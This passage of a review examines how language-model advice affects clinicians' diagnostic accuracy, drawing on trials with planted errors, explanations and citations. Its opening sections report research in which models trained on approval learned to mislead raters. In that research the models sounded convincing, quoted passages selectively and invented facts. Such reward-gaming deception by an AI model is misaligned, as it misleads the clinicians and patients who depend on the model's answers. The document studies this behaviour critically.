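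Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the scoring model never saw the stories, so it could not reward accuracy, and that the language model saw only the beginning of each story during training. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from that part. Under these conditions, a model can improve its score only by sounding convincing.

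Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two story set-ups with the full text, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt to reason step by step. This time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text seems to have mattered a great deal. They did not repeat the part with human readers, so it is unknown whether people would have accepted fewer wrong answers from the corrected model.

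The flaws weaken the programming result less. The code had cut short about a third of the programming problems, but in the LessWrong version of the critique, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of that effect. In a reply included in the same version, the original researchers argue that withholding the story was realistic, because people rating answers in limited time can't check a long document either.

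The numbers in the two story rows are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary training does. The disagreement is still informative because it depends on whether the person or system giving approval can check the answer. A rater who reads a polished paragraph about a rare disease, with no time to look up the guidelines, is in much the same position as the scoring model that had no access to the story. A specialist with the guidelines open can reward accuracy. Training on approval would therefore make a medical tool more or less misleading depending on which kind of rater its developer mostly used. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive exists and say it has already caused problems in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

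### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A clinician who asks for the reasons behind a diagnosis hopes to hear what led to it, but a model can make up reasons afterwards for any answer, as people sometimes do. The model generates an explanation to fit the question and the conclusion, and that explanation may not describe how it reached the conclusion.

For the multiple-choice questions in their experiment, Steyvers and colleagues first recorded which option the model gave the highest probability, then prompted it separately to explain that option. In their illustrative example, the model gives its answer a probability of 46%, but a person who reads the explanation is 95% confident in that answer. The explanation supports the chosen option but doesn't show how close the alternatives were in probability.

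The quiz by Liu and colleagues gives stronger evidence. Claude argued persuasively for whichever side the researchers assigned it, so its arguments can't have led it to the answer.

A model can also do this without being assigned a side. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original story experiment with its flaws intact, the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions. The choice of letter had almost nothing to do with the story, yet the explanations still used the story to justify the answer. Models trained this way also made up quotations and facts to support their answers.

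Wen and colleagues also describe how training changed the arguments for wrong answers. Before training, a model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which readers caught easily. After training, its arguments were more consistent. Some quoted real passages selectively, and these arguments were hard to fault even for readers who checked them against the story. The errors in the experiment's code make it doubtful that normal training has the same effect, but the examples show why readers shouldn't treat consistency as a sign of truth.

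An argument can mislead even when every statement in it is true. A model could argue that the resident's young patient with fevers has Still's disease, citing only accurate findings, and not mention that nobody has taken blood cultures. The resident can catch an invented fact by checking the stated reasons, but also has to ask what else could cause these findings. A later section covers trials that vary the explanation to test whether doctors do better when they see a model's reasons.

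### Do newer models signal doubt better?

One objection is that this evidence comes from old or small models, and that newer ones make fewer mistakes and express uncertainty more openly. The objection has some basis, since the table from Steyvers and colleagues shows that even GPT-3.5's probabilities contained usable information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong. A developer could train a model to put that information into words.

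Steyvers and colleagues estimated how much it would help if a model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only the ratings from their second experiment in which the two happened to match, so that "I am not sure" appeared on the model's lowest-confidence answers. Readers' calibration and discrimination improved for all three models. The readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. A clinician could gain more from the warning, because they can order a test or ask a specialist.

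Ayadi's results also show that models don't all overstate their certainty. The medically trained model hedged about as often as the doctors, and Mistral hedged more. But hedges help a clinician find the wrong answers only if they appear mostly in those answers. A model that added "this may not apply to every patient" to every answer would hedge often without giving that help.

A direct test would sort a current model's medical answers by how sure they sound and count the errors in each group. None of the studies above did this. Shekar and colleagues used GPT-3, Steyvers and colleagues used models available by 2024, and Ayadi used models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The error rates in these studies almost certainly overstate how often the leading models of 2026 are wrong, but they don't show whether those models sound any less sure when they are wrong.

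## How much does wrong advice lower clinicians' accuracy?

The most direct evidence comes from a trial in Pakistan, in which researchers planted mistakes in a language model's advice. Physicians who had faulty advice for half their cases scored about 14 percentage points lower than physicians who had sound advice for every case. Nobody in the trial worked without the model, so this difference does not show how much faulty advice lowers accuracy compared with no advice. Other trials have found physicians slow to follow a model even when it was right.

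### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint later published in NEJM AI (2026), reports a trial that a team at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, or written patient cases.

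The physicians could use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and they also had their usual reference sources. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's public record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

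For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The marks for all these parts made up a reasoning score.

| Measure | Sound advice in all six cases | Wrong advice in three of the six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
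|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the shortfall in the three with errors. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the shortfall comes entirely from the altered ones and is twice as large there, at about 28 points of reasoning score and 37 points of diagnostic accuracy. On that assumption, physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first in just over half of the altered cases, compared with nine in ten when the advice was sound. The reasoning scores also varied more in the group with errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7), as one would expect if physicians scored much lower on some cases and no lower on others.

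About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The errors couldn't have misled participants who never opened the recommendations, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the averages. The course evidently didn't prevent the losses in accuracy, but we don't know whether it reduced them because the trial included no untrained physicians.

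### What the comparison leaves out

The 14 points are the distance between good advice and bad advice. Part of that distance is help that the physicians with faulty advice never received, and only the rest is harm. For any one altered case:

shortfall = (score with sound advice − score with no advice) + (score with no advice − score with wrong advice)

Only the second bracket measures judgement that the physician lost by consulting the model, and measuring it requires a group that works without one.

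An earlier trial by the same group, run between December 2024 and May 2025, suggests how large the first bracket could be. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan who had also taken AI training had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes. Those with access to a language model averaged 71.4% on a similar reasoning score, and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points, close to the 28-point shortfall estimated above for the altered cases. If sound advice raised scores as much in the later trial, physicians who received wrong advice did about as well as they would have with no advice.

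That reading probably understates the harm from wrong advice. Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% in the later trial, well above the 71.4% in the earlier one, so the later cases may have been easier. If so, sound advice would have raised accuracy less, and more of the shortfall would be harm from the wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. The AI in that study may not have been a language model.

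The Lahore result is unlikely to be due to chance, despite the small sample. The team planned for 25 physicians in each group, enough to detect a difference of 8 points, according to its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025). It recruited 22 in each and found a larger difference. The greater weakness is that only three cases contained errors, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. It would have been smaller with mistakes that an alert doctor notices at once and larger with mistakes that fitted most of the patient's findings.

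Errors in half the cases are also far more than a doctor would tolerate from a clinical tool. Some physicians may have noticed a mistake and trusted the remaining advice less, as the quiz takers described earlier did after catching Claude arguing for a wrong answer. If so, part of the shortfall came from rejecting sound advice. The physicians may also have been more alert than users of a more reliable tool.

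### Errors that nobody planted

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) examines the mistakes a model makes by itself. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using 40 cases chosen for their difficulty. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons as the conversation went on. In the rest, it ran in the background without showing the physician anything.

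The hidden suggestions provide a comparison that the Lahore trial lacks. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. Many physicians would therefore have made the same mistake unaided, probably because the same misleading features of the case led both them and the model to the wrong diagnosis. Seeing the suggestion might account for 17 percentage points of the matches, so counting every match as automation bias would overstate the effect.

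Even those 17 points are uncertain. Physicians had about twice the odds of matching a wrong suggestion when they could see it, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.89 to 5.19, which is compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

Overall, the assistant helped. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 74.6% of assisted consultations, compared with 62.3% of unassisted ones. Accuracy of the first diagnosis rose from 47.8% to 57%, but that increase was not statistically significant. The benefit may be smaller in an ordinary clinic, because the study did not allow physicians to look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

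Whether errors are planted or natural affects how many correct judgements a wrong answer can overturn. Physicians in the Lahore trial ranked the correct diagnosis first about 90% of the time when they had good advice, so a planted error had a good chance of replacing a correct answer. In the Spanish study, unaided physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first less than half the time, so a wrong suggestion more often replaced one mistake with another or reinforced one the physician was already making.

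### Good advice left unused

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that physicians who could use GPT-4 scored well below the model itself, so they were not simply adopting whatever it wrote. In late 2023 the researchers gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. All could use conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases had never been published, so they could not have been in the model's training data.

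Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it.

Every physician whose chat transcript survived had used the model, so lack of interest doesn't explain the result. Some may have read the right diagnosis and rejected it. Others may never have seen it, because they had no training and wrote their prompts as they went, while the researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because it gave points for writing out the evidence for and against each diagnosis. A model can do this at length in seconds, but a doctor short of time may not.

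Physicians did not record a diagnosis before consulting GPT-4, so a correct adoption rate cannot be calculated from this trial. The result is not evidence of good judgement either, because a doctor who ignored everything the model produced would also resist all its errors, while losing all its help.

In the earlier trial in Pakistan, by contrast, the model alone scored 11.5 points above the physicians who used it, and they scored 27.5 points above those who didn't. Using the model therefore closed about 70% of the roughly 39-point gap between the model and physicians working without it. The physicians who used it may have been better at getting help because they had taken a course in using language models. They may also have needed more help, since their colleagues without the model scored far lower than the Americans had. Physicians who follow so much of a model's good advice may well follow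 more of its bad advice too. That would fit the losses in the later Lahore trial, but different people took part and the two trials can't establish the link.

Physicians may also find some kinds of advice easier to accept. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial of 92 practising physicians, run between November 2023 and April 2024, that used five cases about treatment and further testing instead of diagnosis. Physicians with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with only conventional resources, but no better than GPT-4 alone. A plausible explanation is that doctors can add a test or precaution to a management plan without giving anything up, whereas accepting a new leading diagnosis means abandoning the old one, though the trial did not test this.

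Ignoring correct advice can also harm patients. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026) tested a system, which was not a language model, that used heart ultrasound measurements to identify severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The system correctly identified every case that independent experts had confirmed. Without it, cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. Their reports, especially those of the most experienced cardiologists, changed little after they saw the system's output.

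### Revising a decision about chest pain

Comparing physicians' answers before and after advice shows more directly when they change their minds. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a patient's heart tracing and a video of an actor playing the patient, who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment, and could revise each answer after getting help from GPT-4. For two questions the help was a prepared response, and for the other two they could chat freely with the model.

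The patient was a white man in one version of the video and a Black woman in the other. Scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. Most of the improvement came on the first question, about what to do immediately. Only 12% of the physicians had initially chosen the correct answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. 62% had preferred a daily low dose and an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have asked the patient to return in a week.

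These physicians were willing to change their minds, but some of the improvement may have other causes. No group reconsidered its answers without help, so a second look alone could account for part of the gain. The model also received a written summary that stated the abnormality on the heart tracing, whereas the physicians had to notice it themselves. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the patient's formal risk category would have been the same either way.

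The study also can't show how physicians would have responded to a wrong answer on that first question, because the prepared response was correct. When the researchers repeated their prompts in May 2024, however, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, which most of the physicians had initially chosen, instead of the emergency department. A later version of ChatGPT could therefore have reinforced their mistake, and a count of changed answers would not have included this effect.

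### Copied diagnoses in real clinics

There is less evidence from real consultations. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients in two of the three groups described their problem to PreA, which ran on a small OpenAI model, before seeing the specialist. PreA then produced a report with the history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist spent about 15 seconds reading this report on the patient's phone before the consultation. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own and 4.4 minutes for patients who had not used it.

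Tao and colleagues tested whether specialists were adopting the PreA chatbot's assessments without thinking for themselves. They used a program called a classifier to predict from the specialists' notes which patients had used PreA. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.57, close to what guessing would achieve. In separate comparisons of the history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment, they also found no significant differences between the groups. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

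This test can't support so strong a conclusion. A classifier detects features that distinguish one large set of notes from another, while anchoring changes a note only when the chatbot's suggestion differs from what the specialist would have concluded alone. Suppose PreA was wrong for 5% of the 691 patients who used it unaided, and misled the specialist in half of those cases. About 17 patients would then leave with a wrong diagnosis, but the classifier would have almost nothing to detect, because each of their notes would look like an ordinary note about a patient with some other disease.

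The trial's design also made copying harder to detect. The researchers put the report on the patient's phone so that specialists could not paste it into their notes. Many of the notes were also incomplete. The diagnoses in PreA's reports and the specialists' notes agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in no more than 5.7%, and in the rest the specialist had recorded none. When specialists did record a diagnosis, it matched PreA's more than 90% of the time. This could be because PreA was usually right or because the specialists followed its reports.

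The specialists' accounts suggest some influence. Of the 111, 72 rated PreA as useful for their clinical decisions, and 63 of these named its preliminary diagnoses among the most valuable features. The suggestions could hardly have been useful without affecting what at least some specialists thought. That influence may have been entirely beneficial. To find out, researchers could establish each patient's correct diagnosis independently and run the chatbot for the control group without showing its reports, as Cusacovich and colleagues did in their simulation. They could then check whether specialists made the same mistakes as the chatbot more often when they had seen its report.

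### Average benefit and the cost of an error

In published studies, clinicians tend to do better with a language model than without one. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2026 meta-analyses (Wang and colleagues; Chen and colleagues) in which assisted clinicians outperformed unassisted ones, on average, on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. The risk of bias was substantial, including publication bias, in which studies with favourable results are more likely to be published. *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* (Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of models that interpret both images and text, also found higher accuracy among assisted physicians.

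As the earlier example of 100 cases showed, clinicians with the same habits can become more accurate with a strong model and less accurate with a weaker one. Some of the variation between studies may therefore reflect how often the model was wrong on the chosen cases rather than how carefully the clinicians read. Readers can't use pooled averages to separate these explanations unless the original studies report results for right and wrong advice separately.

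### When errors become rarer

GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the models behind most of these results, are now several generations old. As models improve, clinicians should receive wrong advice less often, but they may also check it less. The total harm depends on both:

correct diagnoses lost = cases where the clinician would have been right and the model is wrong × share of these in which the clinician follows the model

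Suppose that in 20 of every 1,000 cases the model is wrong and the clinician alone would have been right. A clinician who follows the model in 30% of those 20 cases loses 6 correct diagnoses. A better model might leave only 5 such cases, so even a clinician who had stopped checking altogether would lose no more than 5. A large enough fall in the model's errors therefore outweighs any rise in complacency, because clinicians can't follow the model in more than 100% of these cases.

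The total is reassuring, but this arithmetic doesn't show that the clinician is a useful safeguard. In the second situation, every error reaches the patient unless something else stops it, and the remaining errors may be the most dangerous. The clinician would also struggle to notice if the tool got worse, as ChatGPT apparently did on the chest pain question between 2023 and 2024.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, and between 20% and 46%, depending on their experience, when it was wrong. Each suggestion was only a category on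 a standard scale, with no argument attached. Every radiologist saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much they contributed to the drop in accuracy.

None of the language model trials described here compared different error rates, so none measured whether clinicians check less as errors become rarer. The Lahore trial fixed the rate at three cases in six for everyone in the group with errors. So did *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial of warning signals with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1.

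A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to a model that is wrong in, for example, 5%, 20% or 50% of cases, and compare how they respond to the same few wrong answers. This would be much more expensive because low error rates require many more cases. In the Lahore trial, where the advice was wrong in half the cases, 22 physicians provided up to 66 responses to wrong advice. At an error rate of 5%, collecting that many would take 1,320 cases, or 220 physicians working through six each. With only six cases, most of those physicians wouldn't see even one error, and none would develop the trust that comes from months of using a reliable tool.

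## Do reasons and citations help clinicians catch a wrong answer?

Developers of clinical tools often show the reasons or sources for an answer so that clinicians can check it before they act. If a tool suggests Still's disease because ferritin is raised, for example, a specialist can object that infection also raises ferritin. The opposing view is that reasons persuade people regardless of their quality, so a wrong answer is harder to reject when it comes with a good argument.

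If reasons help clinicians check the model's answers, the correct resistance rate should rise when the model gives reasons. If reasons mainly persuade, the correct adoption rate should rise and the correct resistance rate should fall.

Experiments outside medicine have supported both views. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI system. When the system was wrong, people who saw only its answer recovered from the error 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for those who also read an explanation written by a language model. Those who read explanations also agreed with correct answers more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with AI advice that was right three times in four.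 Explanations improved accuracy there too, but by making people follow the advice more, whether or not it was correct.

One likely reason for the difference is how much the reader can verify. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, while someone judging a car's price can't easily check a claim about its market value. Medicine falls somewhere between the two, because a doctor can see at once whether a model has misquoted the patient's history but needs memory or a reference book to judge a claim about how a disease usually presents.

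### Early evidence from doctors

In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) gave three experienced doctors about 500 sets of patient complaints, each with a diagnosis from the patient's record. The doctors judged whether each diagnosis was a valid hypothesis, first with an explanation from GPT-3.5 and later without one. The researchers had asked GPT-3.5 to explain why the complaints fitted the diagnosis, so its explanations supported whatever diagnosis it received. The three doctors accepted 38, 39 and 48 diagnoses only when they had the explanation, and 11, 17 and 7 only when they didn't. The researchers measured agreement, not accuracy, so the doctors may have been right to accept more diagnoses with the explanations.

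The same doctors also checked the explanations for errors, but they seldom objected to the same explanations. Of 388 explanations for diagnoses that all three accepted, at least one doctor objected to 115, but two or more objected to only 20. Many of the lone objections were valid. One of the researchers, who had medical training, then reviewed 40 explanations that at least two doctors had marked as faulty and found invented symptoms in 24. The doctors' comments had mentioned invented symptoms in 12. Invented symptoms should be the easiest errors to catch, because the doctors could compare the explanations with the real complaints.

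Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations alongside both sound and faulty advice. Unlike the Lahore trial, they also measured how well clinicians did without advice. In the study, 457 American hospital clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the likely causes. The AI system, which was not a language model, explained its advice with images that highlighted what it had relied on.

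Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% unaided. It fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased version of the system, and by 9.1 points when those predictions came with an explanation. The explanations did not significantly reduce the drop (difference 2.3 points, 95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), even though the explanation images showed the biased system relying on irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

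These results with highlighted images may not apply to written reasons. A highlight shows which part of an image the system used, but the clinician has to work out why that part matters. A language model can explain this in words, which is easier to follow and should be easier to dispute.

### Three formats for a model's advice

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written reasons with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from an image quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case had a few sentences about the patient and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from options.

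The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without a model or to see advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The short answer gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The ranked list gave five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a brief justification for each. The step-by-step (chain-of-thought) format gave one diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. The researchers did not correct any mistakes in GPT-4's advice.

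| Format of the advice | Average length (words) | Cases GPT-4 got right (of 20) | Change in radiologists' accuracy against no support (points, 95% confidence interval) | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 63 | 15 | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 209 | 13 (counting only the first diagnosis) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 | 16 | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

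Only step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy significantly over no support. Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher with it than with the short answer, and 9.7 points higher than with the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of them work, says that short answers and lists without elaboration can lead to misplaced confidence.

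The experiment used an old model, a version of GPT-4 with a February 2024 label. The article dates the experiment to November 2025, but the preprint *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions* (2025) had already reported the same results in March of that year.

### Where the gain came from

Step-by-step reasoning did no better than the short answer at helping radiologists reject the model's errors. With either format, they gave the model's wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, as shown in the last column of the table, which is the most direct test of this question. The claim about misplaced confidence therefore fits the ranked list but not the short answer.

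There were also few errors to compare. GPT-4 was wrong in four cases with step-by-step reasoning and in five with the short answer, including two in which the explanation was sound but the diagnosis wasn't. The published percentages and group sizes imply that radiologists matched the wrong diagnosis in 28 of 92 responses with step-by-step reasoning and in 34 of 120 with the short answer. Even if every response were independent, these counts would be compatible with a true difference of ten percentage points in either direction. Some of the wrong cases also differed between the formats, so one format's mistakes may have been more tempting.

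The same figures don't support the idea that reasons make a wrong answer more convincing. The step-by-step text was three times as long as the short answer and argued for its conclusion throughout, but no more radiologists made the error after reading it.

The advantage seems to have come from the cases in which GPT-4 was right. Radiologists then gave its diagnosis about 92% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and about 89% of the time with the short answer, again working back from the published percentages. Since GPT-4 was also right more often in the step-by-step format, these cases contributed to overall accuracy as follows:

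step-by-step reasoning: 16/20 × 92.4% = 73.9 points

short answer: 15/20 × 88.9% = 66.7 points

The difference is 7.2 points, which equals the gap in accuracy between the two groups. About 4.4 of those points come from the extra case that GPT-4 got right, and the other 2.8 come from radiologists following correct answers slightly more often.

Spitzer and colleagues adjusted in two ways for differences in GPT-4's accuracy between formats. After they controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists' odds of answering correctly were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the short answer. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 performed equally well in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. Radiologists' accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6%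 with the short answer and 77.6% without support. They note that this restriction removes the cases in which the support made the most difference. Neither analysis looks separately at GPT-4's wrong answers, so they don't show that radiologists became better at catching them.

When the model's diagnosis was right, errors in its reasoning had little visible effect on radiologists' answers. They gave the correct diagnosis 90.8% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was sound and 94.0% of the time when it contained a mistake. Radiologists may not have checked the reasoning closely, since finding a mistake might have lowered their trust, but many may also have recognised the diagnosis from the scans without needing the explanation.

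None of the radiologists recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so "following" the advice means only that their diagnosis matched it. As in the Spanish consultations, they might have made some of the same mistakes without the advice.

Patients still benefit if reasons lead clinicians to accept more correct answers and no more wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with that pattern, in which showing people which features had influenced a prediction made them follow correct advice more often without making them less resistant to incorrect advice. But this helps only when the model is right, and doesn't make clinicians better at catching its mistakes.

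The radiologists' expertise may also have protected them from wrong answers. Step-by-step reasoning produced the highest accuracy among both general radiologists and specialists, but all of them were qualified in the field. *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, RT Medical's second-hand summary of a South Korean study, reports that readers with subspecialty training resisted well-written explanations of wrong diagnoses, while other readers accepted them.

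### Why the ranked list did worst

Radiologists often gave the first diagnosis on a ranked list even when it was wrong. They did so 80.0% of the time when the explanation for it was also wrong, and 63.3% of the time when the explanation was sound. A ranked list might seem the safest format, because doctors learn to write a differential diagnosis to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

One of the 20 cases was a 59-year-old woman with a painful, inflamed right eye that had been blind for years. Scans found a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The step-by-step answer correctly identified a melanoma that had spread from the eye. The ranked list put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by lymphoma, an inflammatory condition of the eye socket, sarcoma and sarcoidosis. It included reasons why the widespread masses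 suited carcinoma and why each alternative fitted less well. Melanoma wasn't on the list, so a radiologist could agree with every comparison and still miss the diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five creates an illusion of completeness. They draw on 1978 research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. That research found that people who see several named causes tend to underestimate what the diagram omits. If the same happened here, the list encouraged errors of omission.

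Missing diagnoses can't explain every case, however. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, but in three of those it ranked the right diagnosis second. Some of its wrong first choices may have been near misses that unaided radiologists would also have chosen. Counting how often the radiologists without support made the same mistakes on the same cases would test this.

The list's poor result also makes it harder to conclude that reasons in general help clinicians catch errors. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the list lacked explicit reasoning, but their own example gives a reason for every entry, and the lists were on average slightly longer than the step-by-step answers. Both formats gave reasons, but the step-by-step answers used them to build up a single diagnosis, while the lists used them to rank several. The ranking may have led radiologists to compare the options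 with one another instead of checking whether each one fit the patient.

### Answers with sources attached

A citation should be easier to verify than an argument, because the clinician can compare the answer with a text that the model didn't write. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before a language model answers. The physician study used Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

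The 46 participants were physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology, including three residents. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's choice with the passages it cited, and marked whether each passage supported that choice. After that, they could keep or change their own answer. On these questions, the model gave no argument for its choice, only the cited passages.

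Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answer. Across 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues calculated the rates of correct adoption and correct resistance for all cases, then separately for cases where the physician had judged at least one passage supportive and cases where the physician had not.

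| Physician's view of the citations | Correct adoption rate | Correct resistance rate | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 64.3% (110 of 171) | 64.6% (31 of 48) | 129% |
| At least one judged supportive | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 112% |
| None judged supportive | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 126% |

Overall, physicians showed some judgement, since the rates sum to well above the 100% expected from blind deference. When they judged that a citation supported the answer, however, the sum was only 112%, little better than switching at random with the same frequency. They abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 such cases.

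The physicians' ratings of the citations gave some indication of whether CORA was right. The physicians judged at least one citation supportive in 71% of the cases where CORA was right and they were wrong, and in 48% of those where CORA was wrong and they were right. CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most raters found a supporting citation, and 65.8% when they didn't. Apparent support is therefore a reasonable ground for giving an answer more weight, but the physicians also saw it in about half of the cases where they most needed a warning.

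Without a citation that they found supportive, physicians switched to CORA's answer in only 19 of 75 cases, although it was right in 50 of the 75. The 92% resistance rate therefore overstates how well they recognised wrong answers, since it was high partly because they rejected most of the advice.

Chanda and colleagues think physicians often mistook a relevant passage for a supporting one. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the drug is the best choice for the patient. They add that no source could truly have supported an incorrect answer, but this assumes that the exam's answer key was correct and the guidelines and textbook agreed with it.

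### What the citation figures compare

Every physician saw citations on every question, and the table groups the results by how each physician rated those citations, not by random assignment. The rows labelled supportive and not supportive therefore contain different questions as well as different citations.

Physicians also rated the passages after they had seen CORA's answer. A physician who was already leaning towards the answer may have rated the passage more generously for that reason and then switched. The instructions asked physicians to rate support separately from whether they thought the answer was correct, but if they didn't manage to, the figures exaggerate how much the citations themselves changed decisions.

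The row without support doesn't show how physicians would respond to a tool that gives no citations. The physicians in that row had read cited passages that they thought failed to back the answer, which is itself a reason for doubt. They wouldn't have that reason with an uncited answer, so physicians might resist it less than 92% of the time.

In an experiment that Chanda and colleagues cite, people reported more trust in a model's answers when the answers came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. This is better evidence that citations have an effect of their own, but the participants weren't experts, and reporting more trust doesn't mean they would have changed a decision. To test for this effect in physicians, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

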